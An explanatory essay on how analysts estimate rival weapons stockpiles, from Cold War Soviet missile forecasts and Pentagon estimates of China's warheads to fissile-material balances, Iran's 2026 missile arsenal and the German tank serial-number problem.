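Between 1969 and 1972, American and British newspapers repeatedly reported that the Soviet missile programme was "leveling off" or "petering out". Wohlstetter found that outside advisers and unnamed officials had treated short pauses in building launchers for one type of missile as evidence of a slowdown. The pauses may have had ordinary causes, such as the Russian winter, which coincided with the start of the American budget debate. The Soviets also tended to build fewer launchers while developing and testing a better missile, so a pause could come just before a new round of building.

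A pause is some evidence that a programme has ended, but often not much. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that the rival has stopped for good, and that a continuing programme has an idle year one time in four. After one idle year, the chance that the programme has ended is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 31%

An analyst who declares the build-up over after the first idle year will be wrong more than two times in three. After two idle years, the probability that the build-up is continuing is 64%, if a continuing programme's idle years are independent of each other.

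### Deciding what the rival needs

When analysts don't know how many weapons a rival plans to build, they often estimate how many it needs. They may base that estimate on their own government's reasoning, a mistake intelligence officers call mirror-imaging. The CIA did something similar when it decided which supply route Hanoi ought to prefer.

In 1964 and 1965 the Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs, about as many as some Western strategists thought were enough to deter an attack. In April 1965 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a strategic force as large as America's. Two years later they had 570. According to Wohlstetter, commentators then said that the Soviets naturally wanted to catch up and, when the Soviets passed the American total, that they wanted only equality. Commentators kept raising the supposed need to fit the latest count,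 so it didn't help predict the next one.

In experiments, people have overestimated how widely others share their choices. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought that 67% would refuse, so at least one group overestimated how many students shared its choice.

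Even when analysts understand a rival's doctrine, they can misjudge the size of its stockpile. Suppose a government wants to be sure that 50 of its warheads would reach their targets after an enemy had struck first. If half would survive the attack and 80% of the survivors would get past missile defences, it needs 50 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 125 warheads. If it comes to believe that only 20% would survive and half of those would get through, the same doctrine requires 500 warheads, four times as many.

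In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) explains China's recent expansion in much the same way. In the 1980s China's leaders wanted to be able to strike back at Soviet cities, and once they could, they stopped building. After 2011 they came to see the United States as their main adversary and worried that American missile defences and precise weapons could defeat their small force. In 2015 and 2016 they decided how large a new force should be. China still describes its arsenal as the minimum it needs.

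The Pentagon saw China's needs differently. In 2020 it thought China's nuclear improvements would probably outpace anything "any adversary" could do to threaten China's ability to retaliate. Assumptions about what a country needs can also make estimates too high. Some American officials argued at the time that China wanted parity with the United States, which would have meant thousands of warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* found no evidence that China had this goal.

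### China's warheads, edition by edition

The US Defense Department sends Congress an unclassified report on China's military every year, and the 2020 edition was the first to estimate how many nuclear warheads China has. The figures below for the 2023 and 2024 editions come from the department's own summaries. Those for the other editions come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), the U.S. Air Force's *China Military Power Report Details Advances, Goals in 2020*, Exchange Monitor, and Korda's *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026).

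| Edition | Date of evidence | Warheads | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Late 2019 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
| November 2021 | December 2020 | – | Up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| November 2022 | End of 2021 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| October 2023 | May 2023 | More than 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2024 | More than 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
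| December 2025 | End of 2024 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 |

The December 2025 edition was still the latest in November 2026, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

China has never disclosed how many warheads it has, so the table can only compare American forecasts with later American estimates, which could also be wrong. Two outside estimates are close to those later ones. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 600, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) puts it at 620, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). But Kristensen and Korda also help write SIPRI's nuclear estimates and use the Pentagon's reports as a source, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

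The 2020 forecast was far too low, judging by the department's later estimates. The department had expected the stockpile to take up to a decade to double, but it doubled in about two years. If the stockpile had started at 210 and doubled smoothly over ten years, it would have reached about 290 by mid-2024. The later estimate for that date was more than 600, so r was at most 0.48. For the increase alone, r was about 0.2, which is worse than the 0.33 that Wohlstetter found for Soviet ICBMs. Both ratios use the forecast's minimum, because the forecast said "at least".

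Most of the error came from expecting the wrong rate of growth, and old evidence explains only a little of it. The Pentagon's figures imply that the stockpile doubled about every three years between late 2019 and mid-2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the November 2021 edition covered developments only up to December 2020. At that rate of growth, a ten-month delay gives an r of 0.82.

Part of the apparent growth may also come from a change in what the department counted. Its 2020 figure covered only "operational" warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimated 290 for the same date, including some bombs for aircraft and warheads made for missiles and submarines not yet in service. Without those, its estimate would have been about 215. If some of these warheads entered the Pentagon's total as their missiles came into service, China built fewer warheads than the table suggests.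 An increase from 290 in late 2019 to 620 at the start of 2026 gives a doubling time of between five and six years.

### What the silo fields changed

In the summer of 2021, private researchers and a US Air Force institute found three fields of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* credits the Middlebury Institute with finding the first, near Yumen, which became public on 30 June. The Federation of American Scientists announced the second, near Hami, on 26 July, and the Air Force institute announced the third, in Inner Mongolia, on 12 August. Together they have room for about 320 missiles. A year earlier, the Pentagon had estimated that China had about 100 ICBMs and expected perhaps 150.

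Kristensen and Korda (2021) date the start of work at the Yumen field to March 2020, so the public learned of it 15 months after work began. The Hami field became public sooner, about five months after work began, probably because researchers by then knew what to look for.

The discovery raised the number of missiles that China might deploy, but the silos, like the roofs over the suspected Soviet chemical depots, showed capacity rather than the number of warheads. According to CounterVortex's *China*, which condenses the Federation's analysis, China's ICBMs could then carry about 185 warheads. The total would rise to 415 if every silo at Yumen and Hami held a missile with one warhead, and to 875 if each missile had three. It would be lower than either figure if China left many silos empty to confuse an attacker.

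American officials had been revising their views before the silo discoveries, so the discoveries were probably not the only reason for the jump in the Pentagon's forecast that November. Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, testified in April that China was well ahead of the pace needed to double its stockpile by 2030 (*Statement of Charles A. Richard*, 2021). He also mentioned new silos on a "potentially large-scale". The discoveries probably did more to convince people outside the government. TribLive lists other developments cited in connection with the higher forecast, including China's new nuclear bombers and statements in its official media that it needed 1,000 weapons.

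By the end of 2025, the Pentagon believed that China had put missiles in more than 100 of the silos. Korda wrote that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have had other sources.

### A forecast that may now be too high

In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) criticises the Pentagon for continuing to underestimate China. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command after Richard, as saying that China had outpaced every previous estimate. That was true of the 2020 estimate, but not of two earlier ones by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. In 1984 the agency predicted that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China still hasn't reached. In 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020, which was about twice the Pentagon's 2020 figure,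 though China passed 460 only two or three years later.

The Pentagon's current forecast of 1,000 warheads could also turn out too high. The Pentagon said in its latest edition that China's warhead production had slowed in 2024, and SIPRI thinks China added only about 20 in 2025. At that rate China would have 720 at the end of 2030, and it would have to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by then. The Pentagon has kept its forecast anyway, and the forecast might itself have become an anchor. In *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Pentagon had simply extended the growth rate of 2019–2021. But the slowdown may be temporary, since China has far more silos than it has filled and is building reactors that could supply more plutonium.

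### Three thousand warheads in tunnels

The highest estimate of China's arsenal came from a Georgetown University project in 2011. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist, and his students had spent three years collecting Chinese documents, videos and satellite images of the tunnels where China's missile force hides its weapons. Chinese media had reported that the tunnels ran for about 5,000 kilometres. Karber suggested that such a large network might conceal up to 3,000 warheads, when most outside estimates were around 240.

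His question was fair, because analysts had plainly not seen inside most of the tunnels. But most specialists rejected the figure. Hui Zhang argued in 2012 that a country with few missiles has a strong reason to dig long tunnels, because it can't risk losing many missiles in a first strike. China also seemed to have too little plutonium. At four kilograms each, 3,000 warheads would take 12 tons, and independent estimates of China's military plutonium were around two tons.

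Karber's sources for the warhead numbers were also weak. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced some of them to an anonymous internet post from 1995. In 2012 General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, said he saw no reason to think that China had hundreds or thousands more warheads than American intelligence believed. A few people defended high numbers, including Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian missile general who estimated 1,600–1,800 warheads. Even after the arsenal's rapid growth since then, current estimates are only about a fifth of 3,000.

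## Estimating a stockpile from its production

Hui Zhang checked the estimate of 3,000 Chinese warheads against China's plutonium production. The same method can work for any stockpile that comes from a few factories or depends on a scarce ingredient, including missiles and, more recently, AI chips.

The calculation is called a material balance, and it works like a bank statement:

stockpile now = opening stock + production + imports − use − losses − destruction

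For missiles, "use" means those the owner fires, "losses" those that wear out or that the owner scraps, and "destruction" those the enemy bombs. Analysts can estimate most of these numbers without finding the stockpile.

Estimates based on production can err in either direction, unlike counts, which tend to be too low. An analyst who doesn't know about a factory will get too small a total, while one who assumes that every factory always runs at full capacity will get one that is too large.

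Small errors in the yearly figures add up. If a factory makes 100 missiles a year and each year's figure may be off by 10, the ten-year total of 1,000 may be off by about 32 if the yearly errors are independent, because they partly cancel. If the analysts repeat one wrong assumption about the factory every year, the total may be off by 100.

Subtracting the missiles already fired makes the percentage error larger. If the owner has fired exactly 800 of the 1,000 missiles, 200 are left, but the error is still 32 or 100 missiles. An error of 100 therefore grows from 10% of production to 50% of the stockpile.

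A rough balance can still set a useful upper limit. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from a group of independent nuclear experts, puts China's plutonium in or available for weapons at about three tons, enough for 750 warheads at four kilograms each. To reach the Pentagon's forecast of 1,000 warheads by 2030, China would need more plutonium or designs that use only three kilograms each. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, base their warhead estimates partly on this kind of limit. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) cut its highest projection of Soviet warheads by a few thousand from the previous year's, partly because of limits on nuclear material.

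### Plutonium

Producing plutonium takes two steps, and both leave evidence. Governments irradiate uranium in a reactor to make the plutonium, then dissolve the used fuel to extract it, which is called reprocessing.

A reactor's plutonium output is closely tied to its heat output. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly 0.9 grams of weapon-grade plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. If analysts can work out the reactor's power, for instance from its cooling system, and how much of the year it runs, they can calculate the rest. For a 2,000-megawatt reactor that runs 75% of the time:

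2,000 × 365 × 0.75 × 0.9 g = 493 kg a year

Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, attributes about 500 kilograms a year to each of the later Soviet graphite reactors and 145 tons to all the Soviet production reactors together. The running time is often the least certain number. If the reactor in the example ran only 60% of the time, it made 394 kilograms.

Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas trapped inside it. About a gram comes out for every kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium. The gas hardly reacts with anything and has a half-life of nearly 11 years, so it spreads around the world and builds up in the air. During the Cold War, analysts measured the total in the atmosphere, subtracted what Western plants had released, and attributed the remainder to the Soviet Union.

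Measuring krypton in the air works well if secret plants made a large share of the plutonium. Suppose the krypton corresponds to 20 tons of plutonium, give or take one ton, and known plants account for 17. The secret plants then made three tons, give or take one, so a 5% error becomes a 33% error. Civilian plants make the estimate harder because their fuel spends longer in the reactor and releases more krypton per kilogram of plutonium. The method also misses any fuel that the owner hasn't yet reprocessed.

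The evidence could support quite different totals. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), a summary of a declassified 1961 American estimate, reports that analysts had located two major production sites but reached varying estimates of how much those sites had made.

A third method requires a government to let inspectors into its reactors. The physicist Steve Fetter proposed it in 1993 and called it nuclear archaeology. The graphite blocks in an old reactor contain traces of elements such as boron and titanium, and neutrons gradually change the mix of isotopes in these elements. By measuring that mix in samples from different parts of the core, inspectors can calculate how many neutrons the graphite absorbed over its lifetime, and so how much plutonium the reactor made. Tests on retired reactors suggest that the estimate can be accurate to within a few per cent. However, the graphite doesn't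 show where the plutonium went afterwards.

### Enriched uranium

Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Enrichment plants raise that share to about 90% for weapons. Engineers measure a plant's work in separative work units (SWU), and making a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 SWU.

Podvig reconstructed Soviet production by working out when each of the four Soviet enrichment plants opened, expanded and changed its machines. Some of the evidence was indirect. One source described the output of the Novouralsk plants as 100 times that of the first plant there in 1950, so he could estimate the later capacity from the earlier one. He then subtracted the work that had gone into other kinds of fuel:

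| | Million SWU | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Total work up to the end of 1987 | 400 | ±20 |
| Power reactors and exports | −107 | ±7 |
| Naval and icebreaker reactors | −28.5 | ±6 |
| Research reactors | −0.5 | small |
| Left for weapon-grade uranium | 264 | ±22 |

The errors combine as √(20² + 7² + 6²) = 22, assuming they are independent. The 264 million units would have made about 1,250 tons of weapon-grade uranium. Podvig puts the uncertainty at ±120 tons, after allowing for doubt about how much uranium-235 the plants left in their waste.

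By September 2010 Russia had used or disposed of 489 of the 1,250 tons. Most of that was 400 tons diluted into reactor fuel for the United States, a well-documented figure. Some of the other figures were little more than guesses. To estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union had used in nuclear tests, Podvig assumed, "rather arbitrarily", that each medium-sized explosion had used 15 kilograms. He got seven tons, which could be off by half, but 3.5 tons matters little beside an error of 120 tons.

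About 760 tons remained, still ±120. The relative error had grown from 5% of the total work to 8% of the work available for weapons and then to 16% of the final stock, even though Podvig made no new large mistake along the way. It keeps growing as Russia uses up its uranium. In SIPRI's table of the international panel's estimates for the start of 2024, the uncertainty is still 120 tons, on a smaller stock:

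| Country | Highly enriched uranium (tons) | Uncertainty (tons) | Uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | ±120 | 18 |
| France | 25 | ±6 | 24 |
| China | 14 | ±3 | 21 |
| India | 5.7 | ±2.3 | 40 |
| Pakistan | 5.3 | ±1.5 | 28 |

The figure for India's uranium is for material meant for naval reactors, and the other figures are for material in weapons or available for them. The table gives no number for North Korea. The American and British figures for weapon material are official. Most of the others are outside estimates, often with large uncertainties, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks* warns.

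Podvig assumes 20 kilograms per warhead, so 120 tons is enough for 6,000 warheads, more than the 5,460 or so that Russia is thought to have. The whole 672 tons would be enough for about 33,600. Russia has far more uranium than its weapons need, so a material balance is a poor way to count its warheads. It is much more useful for China, whose material is scarce.

### The limits of careful accounting

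Even someone who can weigh the material has to live with some error. A large commercial reprocessing plant can handle about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If inspectors can measure that to within 1%, the uncertainty is:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country needs for a first bomb. A good measurement of one plant for one year leaves ten significant quantities, or 80 kilograms, in doubt.

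The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation and they want to limit false alarms to one year in 20, they should raise the alarm only when at least 132 kilograms seem to be missing. A theft would have to be about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of setting off that alarm. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

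Countries also have trouble calculating their own stockpiles from production records. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired, 111.4 tons. The department had all the records that a foreign analyst would lack, but its inventory was still about 2.8 tons, or 350 significant quantities, smaller than the records showed. Most of the difference probably came from measurement errors and material stuck in pipes or waste.

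### The Russian disclosure of 1993

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said in 1993 that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than generally believed. He also said that Russia had over 1,200 tons of highly enriched uranium, more than twice the common estimate.

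If Mikhailov was right, the error ratios were:

warheads: 33,000 / 45,000 = 0.73

uranium: less than 600 / 1,200 = less than 0.5

The mistake about uranium had practical consequences. A year earlier, President George H. W. Bush had announced a deal to buy 500 tons, apparently thinking that this was most of what Russia had.

Mikhailov had a motive to exaggerate, because his ministry was selling the uranium and the Clinton administration was considering buying more, but later evidence supports his uranium figure. Russia finished diluting and delivering the 500 tons in 2013, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates that it still had 680 tons at the start of 2024. If the old belief had been right, Russia would have had less than 100 tons left for all its warheads and reactors. Podvig's reconstruction also agrees with Mikhailov. The Soviet Union and Russia had probably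 used up about 55 of Podvig's 1,250 tons by 1993, which leaves about 1,200. This check isn't fully independent, because Podvig knew of Mikhailov's disclosure when he made his estimate.

The warhead figure is harder to verify because Russia has never published the records behind it. In 1992, before the disclosure, Norris put the former Soviet arsenal at some 12,000 strategic and 15,000 tactical weapons, and thought the true total might be 30,000 or more. The arsenal had been shrinking for several years by then, so his estimate can't be compared directly with the 1986 peak. Later accounts vary. Transitions' *The Changing Nuclear Threat* gives more than 40,000. If 40,000 was the real peak, the ratio for the general belief rises to 0.83, which is still an understatement.

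The 1,200 tons of uranium makes an arsenal of 45,000 warheads plausible but doesn't prove it existed. It comes to 27 kilograms per warhead, more than Podvig's figure of 20. Under 600 tons would have meant less than 13 kilograms per warhead, so people who believed the low uranium figure had some reason to doubt that such a large arsenal was possible.

American intelligence was best at counting warheads on weapons it could see. The 1986 estimate put about 10,000 warheads on some 2,500 intercontinental missile launchers and bombers. That is only 22% of Mikhailov's 45,000, but the analysts' error was smaller than this gap because they weren't trying to count short-range weapons or warheads in storage. Those made up most of the arsenal, and satellites couldn't count them.

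Declassified estimates of Soviet uranium were not always low. The 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at the equivalent of 76 tons of weapon-grade uranium by the middle of that year and forecast about 285 tons by mid-1966. Podvig gives no totals for those dates, but the plant capacities in his paper imply roughly 60 tons by mid-1961 and under 200 by mid-1966. This crude calculation assumes smooth growth between the known dates and 200 SWU per kilogram. If it is about right, the American figure for 1961 was somewhat too high, and the forecast for 1966 was more than 40% too high.

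A change of technology may explain why the error later reversed. In 1961 the analysts were looking for gaseous diffusion plants, which are enormous and use so much electricity that outsiders can estimate their output from the power supply. In 1964 the Soviet Union began switching to gas centrifuges, which need only a small fraction of the power. Novouralsk's capacity rose from about 1.8 million SWU a year in 1962 to 9.5 million in 1979, and Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70% of all Soviet enrichment work up to 1988. An analyst who kept judging output by electricity use would have missed most of that growth. It is unclear how much this misled the classified American estimates, because Mikhailov's figures were compared with what people generally believed, and the classified estimates may have been closer.

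### Iran's missiles in 2026

No later evidence has yet settled the size of Iran's missile arsenal. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, partly to destroy its ballistic missiles. A ceasefire began on 7 April, but Dovhaniuk, in *Bloomberg*, describes repeated exchanges of fire since 8 July. By November, estimates of Iran's remaining missiles were surprisingly high, and almost every term in the balance was in dispute.

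Iran's opening missile stock was uncertain. *US can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, 2026) gives pre-war estimates ranging from 2,500 (Israel's military) to around 6,000 (some outside analysts). The United States hasn't published its own figure.

The lower figure roughly fits what was known about the previous war, in June 2025. Fox News' *Iran says it can strike the US and Israel for two years* reported that Iran came out of that war with 1,000 to 1,500 missiles, down from about 3,000. Ynet's *Israel racing to curb Iran missile surge* later cited Israeli data that put output at about 100 a month. Eight months at that rate would bring the total to 1,800–2,300. Iran probably took months to restart large-scale production, which would lower that total. But an Israeli source quoted in Iran International's *Trump authorized Iran attack after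 Tehran rejected deal* said that about 2,000 heavy missiles had survived the June war, so the first reports in 2025 may have overstated the damage.

Production is also in dispute. In mid-2025 an American official put Iran's output at 50 ballistic missiles a month, while Israeli intelligence reportedly put it at 240. Parkin, in *Always Be Casting*, tried to explain the gap using satellite images. Iran pours solid fuel into most of its missile motors in concrete pits, where it hardens for days, so:

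motors per month = casting pits × (31 / days to harden)

Parkin assumed 44 to 50 pits and a hardening time of seven to ten days, and got 136 to 217 missiles a month, close to the Israeli figure. Leaving out the newest pits and assuming 10 to 14 days lowered the estimate to 62 to 95, nearer the American figure. Parkin concluded that the Israelis were probably estimating what Iran could soon make at full capacity and the Americans what it was actually making. Both estimates could have been right. If Iran can fit two motors into one pit, as some plants elsewhere do, all of Parkin's figures double.

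In late March, American intelligence could confirm that about a third of Iran's missiles had been destroyed and thought that another third were probably damaged, destroyed or buried. In early May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026), an American official said that Iran still had about 70% of its pre-war missiles. President Trump had just put the figure at 18 or 19%. If a third had been destroyed, no more than 67% could have been left even before Iran fired any, so either the March estimate was too high or Iran had replaced many. The official said that Iran had reopened almost all its underground stores, repaired some missiles and finished others that were nearly complete when the war began.

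In November, Bloomberg cited Western intelligence reports that Iran had at least 1,700 ballistic missiles and was making 50 a month, half the pre-war rate. Bloomberg estimated that Iran had fired at least 2,200 since February, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* cites a Wall Street Journal report from a few days later, which gave a US estimate that Iran still had 1,500–2,500 missiles. Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026) adds that the agencies had low confidence in that estimate.

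These figures don't balance with an opening stock of 2,500. At 50 a month, Iran would have built about 400 missiles between February and mid-November. Taking 2,000 as the number left, the middle of the American range:

| Opening stock | After building 400 and firing 2,200 | Destroyed, if 2,000 are left | Share of opening stock destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 700 | Impossible (1,300 short) | – |
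| 4,000 | 2,200 | 200 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 24% |
| 6,000 | 4,200 | 2,200 | 37% |

With 2,500 missiles at the start, Iran would have run short even if the bombing had destroyed none of them. At the bottom of the American range, 1,500, it would still have been 800 short. At least one of the reported figures must be wrong, or the figures must refer to different things.

**An understated opening stock** would be the simplest explanation for the gap. It would also fit the March estimate that a third of the missiles were destroyed, which would require a starting stock of about 5,700. Michael Rubin argues in a Middle East Forum opinion piece, *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War*, that American intelligence undercounted the arsenal by more than 1,000 missiles. He notes that an American general had put it at 3,000 as early as 2022. But the pre-war estimate is classified,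 so nobody outside the government can tell how wrong it was.

The 2,500 may also have been a fair count of Iran's medium-range missiles alone. Ynet, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in April that Iran had started with roughly 2,500 medium-range missiles and kept more than 1,000 of them, within an arsenal of thousands. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran still had thousands of short-range missiles but at most 1,000 that could reach Israel. Many of the missiles Iran fired at its Gulf neighbours were probably short-range, so subtracting them from a stock of medium-range missiles would make that stock seem to run out too soon.

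**Overstated damage** can't explain the gap alone, because an opening stock of 2,500 is too small even with no damage. But with an opening stock of 4,000, overstating the damage makes a large difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that new assessments suggested Trump and his military advisers had overestimated the damage they could do to Iran's missile sites. Bombs that block a tunnel entrance can put missiles out of use for weeks without destroying them, and an analyst who counts those missiles as destroyed will later mistake them for new ones.

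**Rebuilding** would have to be very fast to explain the whole difference. If Iran started with 2,500 missiles, fired 2,200, lost none to bombs and ended with 2,000, it would have had to add 1,700 in eight and a half months, or 200 a month. That is four times the reported output and near the top of Parkin's range for undamaged factories. Stored parts could have helped. South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* also reports that Iran probably received new weapons from Russia, though their number and type aren't public. In August The Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli officials were shocked by how quickly Iran had recovered. They may have been seeing newly built missiles, or ones that had survived all along.

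Some public commentary confuses these explanations. Former Pentagon official Simone Ledeen said in Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* that even 1,500 missiles would mean Iran had replenished more than half of its pre-war stock. Iran would then hold more than half of the 2,500, but some or all of those missiles may never have been lost. The Independent Media Institute's March commentary, *How Flawed Are Weapons Estimates?*, argues that such numbers are better read as political signals than as facts. That seems too dismissive of the launch count, which comes from missiles that radars and witnesses could detect.

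The opening stock is the most valuable number to establish, because every estimate of the damage depends on it. Serial numbers on missile wreckage could help investigators estimate it, if they collect enough wreckage. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, told Bloomberg that public estimates were "all over the map", according to Israel National News' *Iran still has 1,700 ballistic missiles, produces 50 monthly*. He listed the main unknowns as the original stock, the number fired or destroyed and the number replaced, which are nearly all the figures needed to calculate the current stock.

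## Estimating a total from a partial sample

Analysts could use serial numbers on wreckage from Iran's missiles to learn about missiles that nobody has found. If a factory numbers its missiles in order from 1 and one piece of wreckage bears the number 3,100, the factory has made at least 3,100. Analysts can also estimate the total from the overlap between two sources, or by dividing the number of items detected by the detection rate. Each method depends on an assumption about the unseen items that could be wrong.

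### Serial numbers

Suppose an army captures four enemy tanks with the serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. The enemy has made at least 60 tanks, but it would be quite a coincidence if one of the four were the newest. The gaps between the numbers give an idea of how many more there are. As *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains, the 56 unseen tanks numbered below 60 fall into four gaps, counting the one below 19. That is 14 per gap on average, so a reasonable guess is that another 14 tanks lie above 60, which makes 74. With k tanks captured and a highest number of m, the formula is:

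estimate = m + m/k − 1

For the four tanks, that is 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74.

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the formula from the average value of the highest serial number captured. If an army captures k tanks at random from a series numbered 1 to N, the highest number among them will on average be k(N + 1)/(k + 1), or about four-fifths of N when four tanks are captured. Solving for N gives the formula.

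The estimate is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off. For the four captured tanks, a 90% interval runs from 60 to 125. If the enemy had made more than 125 tanks, there would be less than a 5% chance that four captured at random would all be numbered 60 or lower.

Analysts can also assign a probability to every possible total. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) gives an example with three captured tanks, numbered 3, 14 and 15, and a prior belief that the enemy has no more than 35. The median total is 19, the same as the formula gives. There is about an 80% chance that the total is between 15 and 25, and a 7% chance that it is over 30, which matters to a general whose plan would fail against more than 30 tanks. The true number is 20, and capturing nine more tanks narrows the range to 19–20.

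The formula depends on the factory starting at 1 and using every number, and on every tank having the same chance of capture. If nobody knows the starting number, Clark and colleagues show that analysts can use the spread s between the lowest and highest numbers instead:

estimate = s × (1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1

For the same four tanks, s is 41 and the estimate is 67.

### German tanks

In early 1943, American analysts at the embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment. They started with about 2,000 tyres from crashed aircraft and supply dumps in North Africa (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*). Each tyre had a serial number and two letters for the month and year. The manufacturers' month codes were not very secret: Fulda used F-U-L-D-A-M-U-N-S-T-E-R, and Dunlop used "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards. Using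 other methods, the Allies had estimated German production at 900,000 to 1,200,000 tyres a month. From the serial numbers, the analysts estimated 175,500, and German records later showed about 186,100.

The analysts then turned to tanks. The German records come from the armaments ministry under Albert Speer:

| Tanks made per month | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records | Conventional ratio | Serial number ratio |
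|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 | 8.2 | 1.39 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 | 5.7 | 0.90 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 | 4.5 | 0.96 |

Conventional intelligence estimates of German tank production were far too high. The accepted figure for total production to date was about 40,000 when the analysts finished their first tank report, which concluded that the true total was at most 14,000. Ruggles and Brodie attribute the overestimate to the myth of German invincibility, which Nazi propaganda had built on the early victories in Poland and France. The older methods did little to correct it. Conventional analysts had extrapolated from pre-war output using British or American experience, and they had so many contradictory reports from agents and prisoners that they could find support for almost any figure.

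The actual analysis was much messier than the textbook formula, which the statistician Leo Goodman published in 1952. German factories numbered tank chassis in blocks of 100 and often started a new block when they changed the design, leaving the end of the old block unused. The analysts noticed this because too few numbers in their sample came from the end of a block. For the Mark II, for example, 42% of the numbers ended in 00–25 and only 10% in 76–100. If they had assumed that the factories used every number, they would have overestimated production. Gearboxes were easier because their numbers ran without breaks, although the analysts had to allow for spares.

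A few items can be enough for an estimate if their serial numbers form a good series. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Western Allies had only two of Germany's new Panther tanks to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. For one manufacturer, the highest mould number among about 20 tyres was 77, and the analysts estimated that there were 80 moulds. The formula gives the same answer, 77 + 77/20 − 1 ≈ 80. British tyre makers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce, which led to an estimate of 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The real figure was 276. This time the method led the Allies to expect more tanks than they had before.

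Most of the large errors in serial-number estimates were underestimates. Analysts put output of assault guns, which were guns mounted on tank chassis, 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943. Field teams had neglected to collect markings from them, and one collector was known for favoring Panther tanks. A separate study of gun markings estimated assault gun output about right, but nobody adopted its figures. The first estimate of V-2 production was at least 670 rockets, when Germany had made 1,900. Many of the rockets it missed were test rockets, which had their own number series and never landed in England or Belgium.

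The biggest overestimate was of the V-1 flying bomb. The analysts calculated from the numbers on its parts that Germany had made 18,000 in June and July 1944, but the real output was probably no more than 6,000. The parts existed, but the factories had run short of sheet metal and couldn't assemble them.

Serial numbers measure production, so analysts still need a material balance to get from them to a stockpile.

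### A drone numbered 421

Russia's Shahed-136 attack drones, which a factory in Tatarstan builds to an Iranian design, are a present-day example. In late October 2023, a drone with the serial number Ы421 hit Ukraine. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) noted that one marked Ы002 had turned up in early July, so Russia had probably made at least 420 in under four months. The article described this as a minimum. If the factory had made only 420, it would have been about half a year behind schedule.

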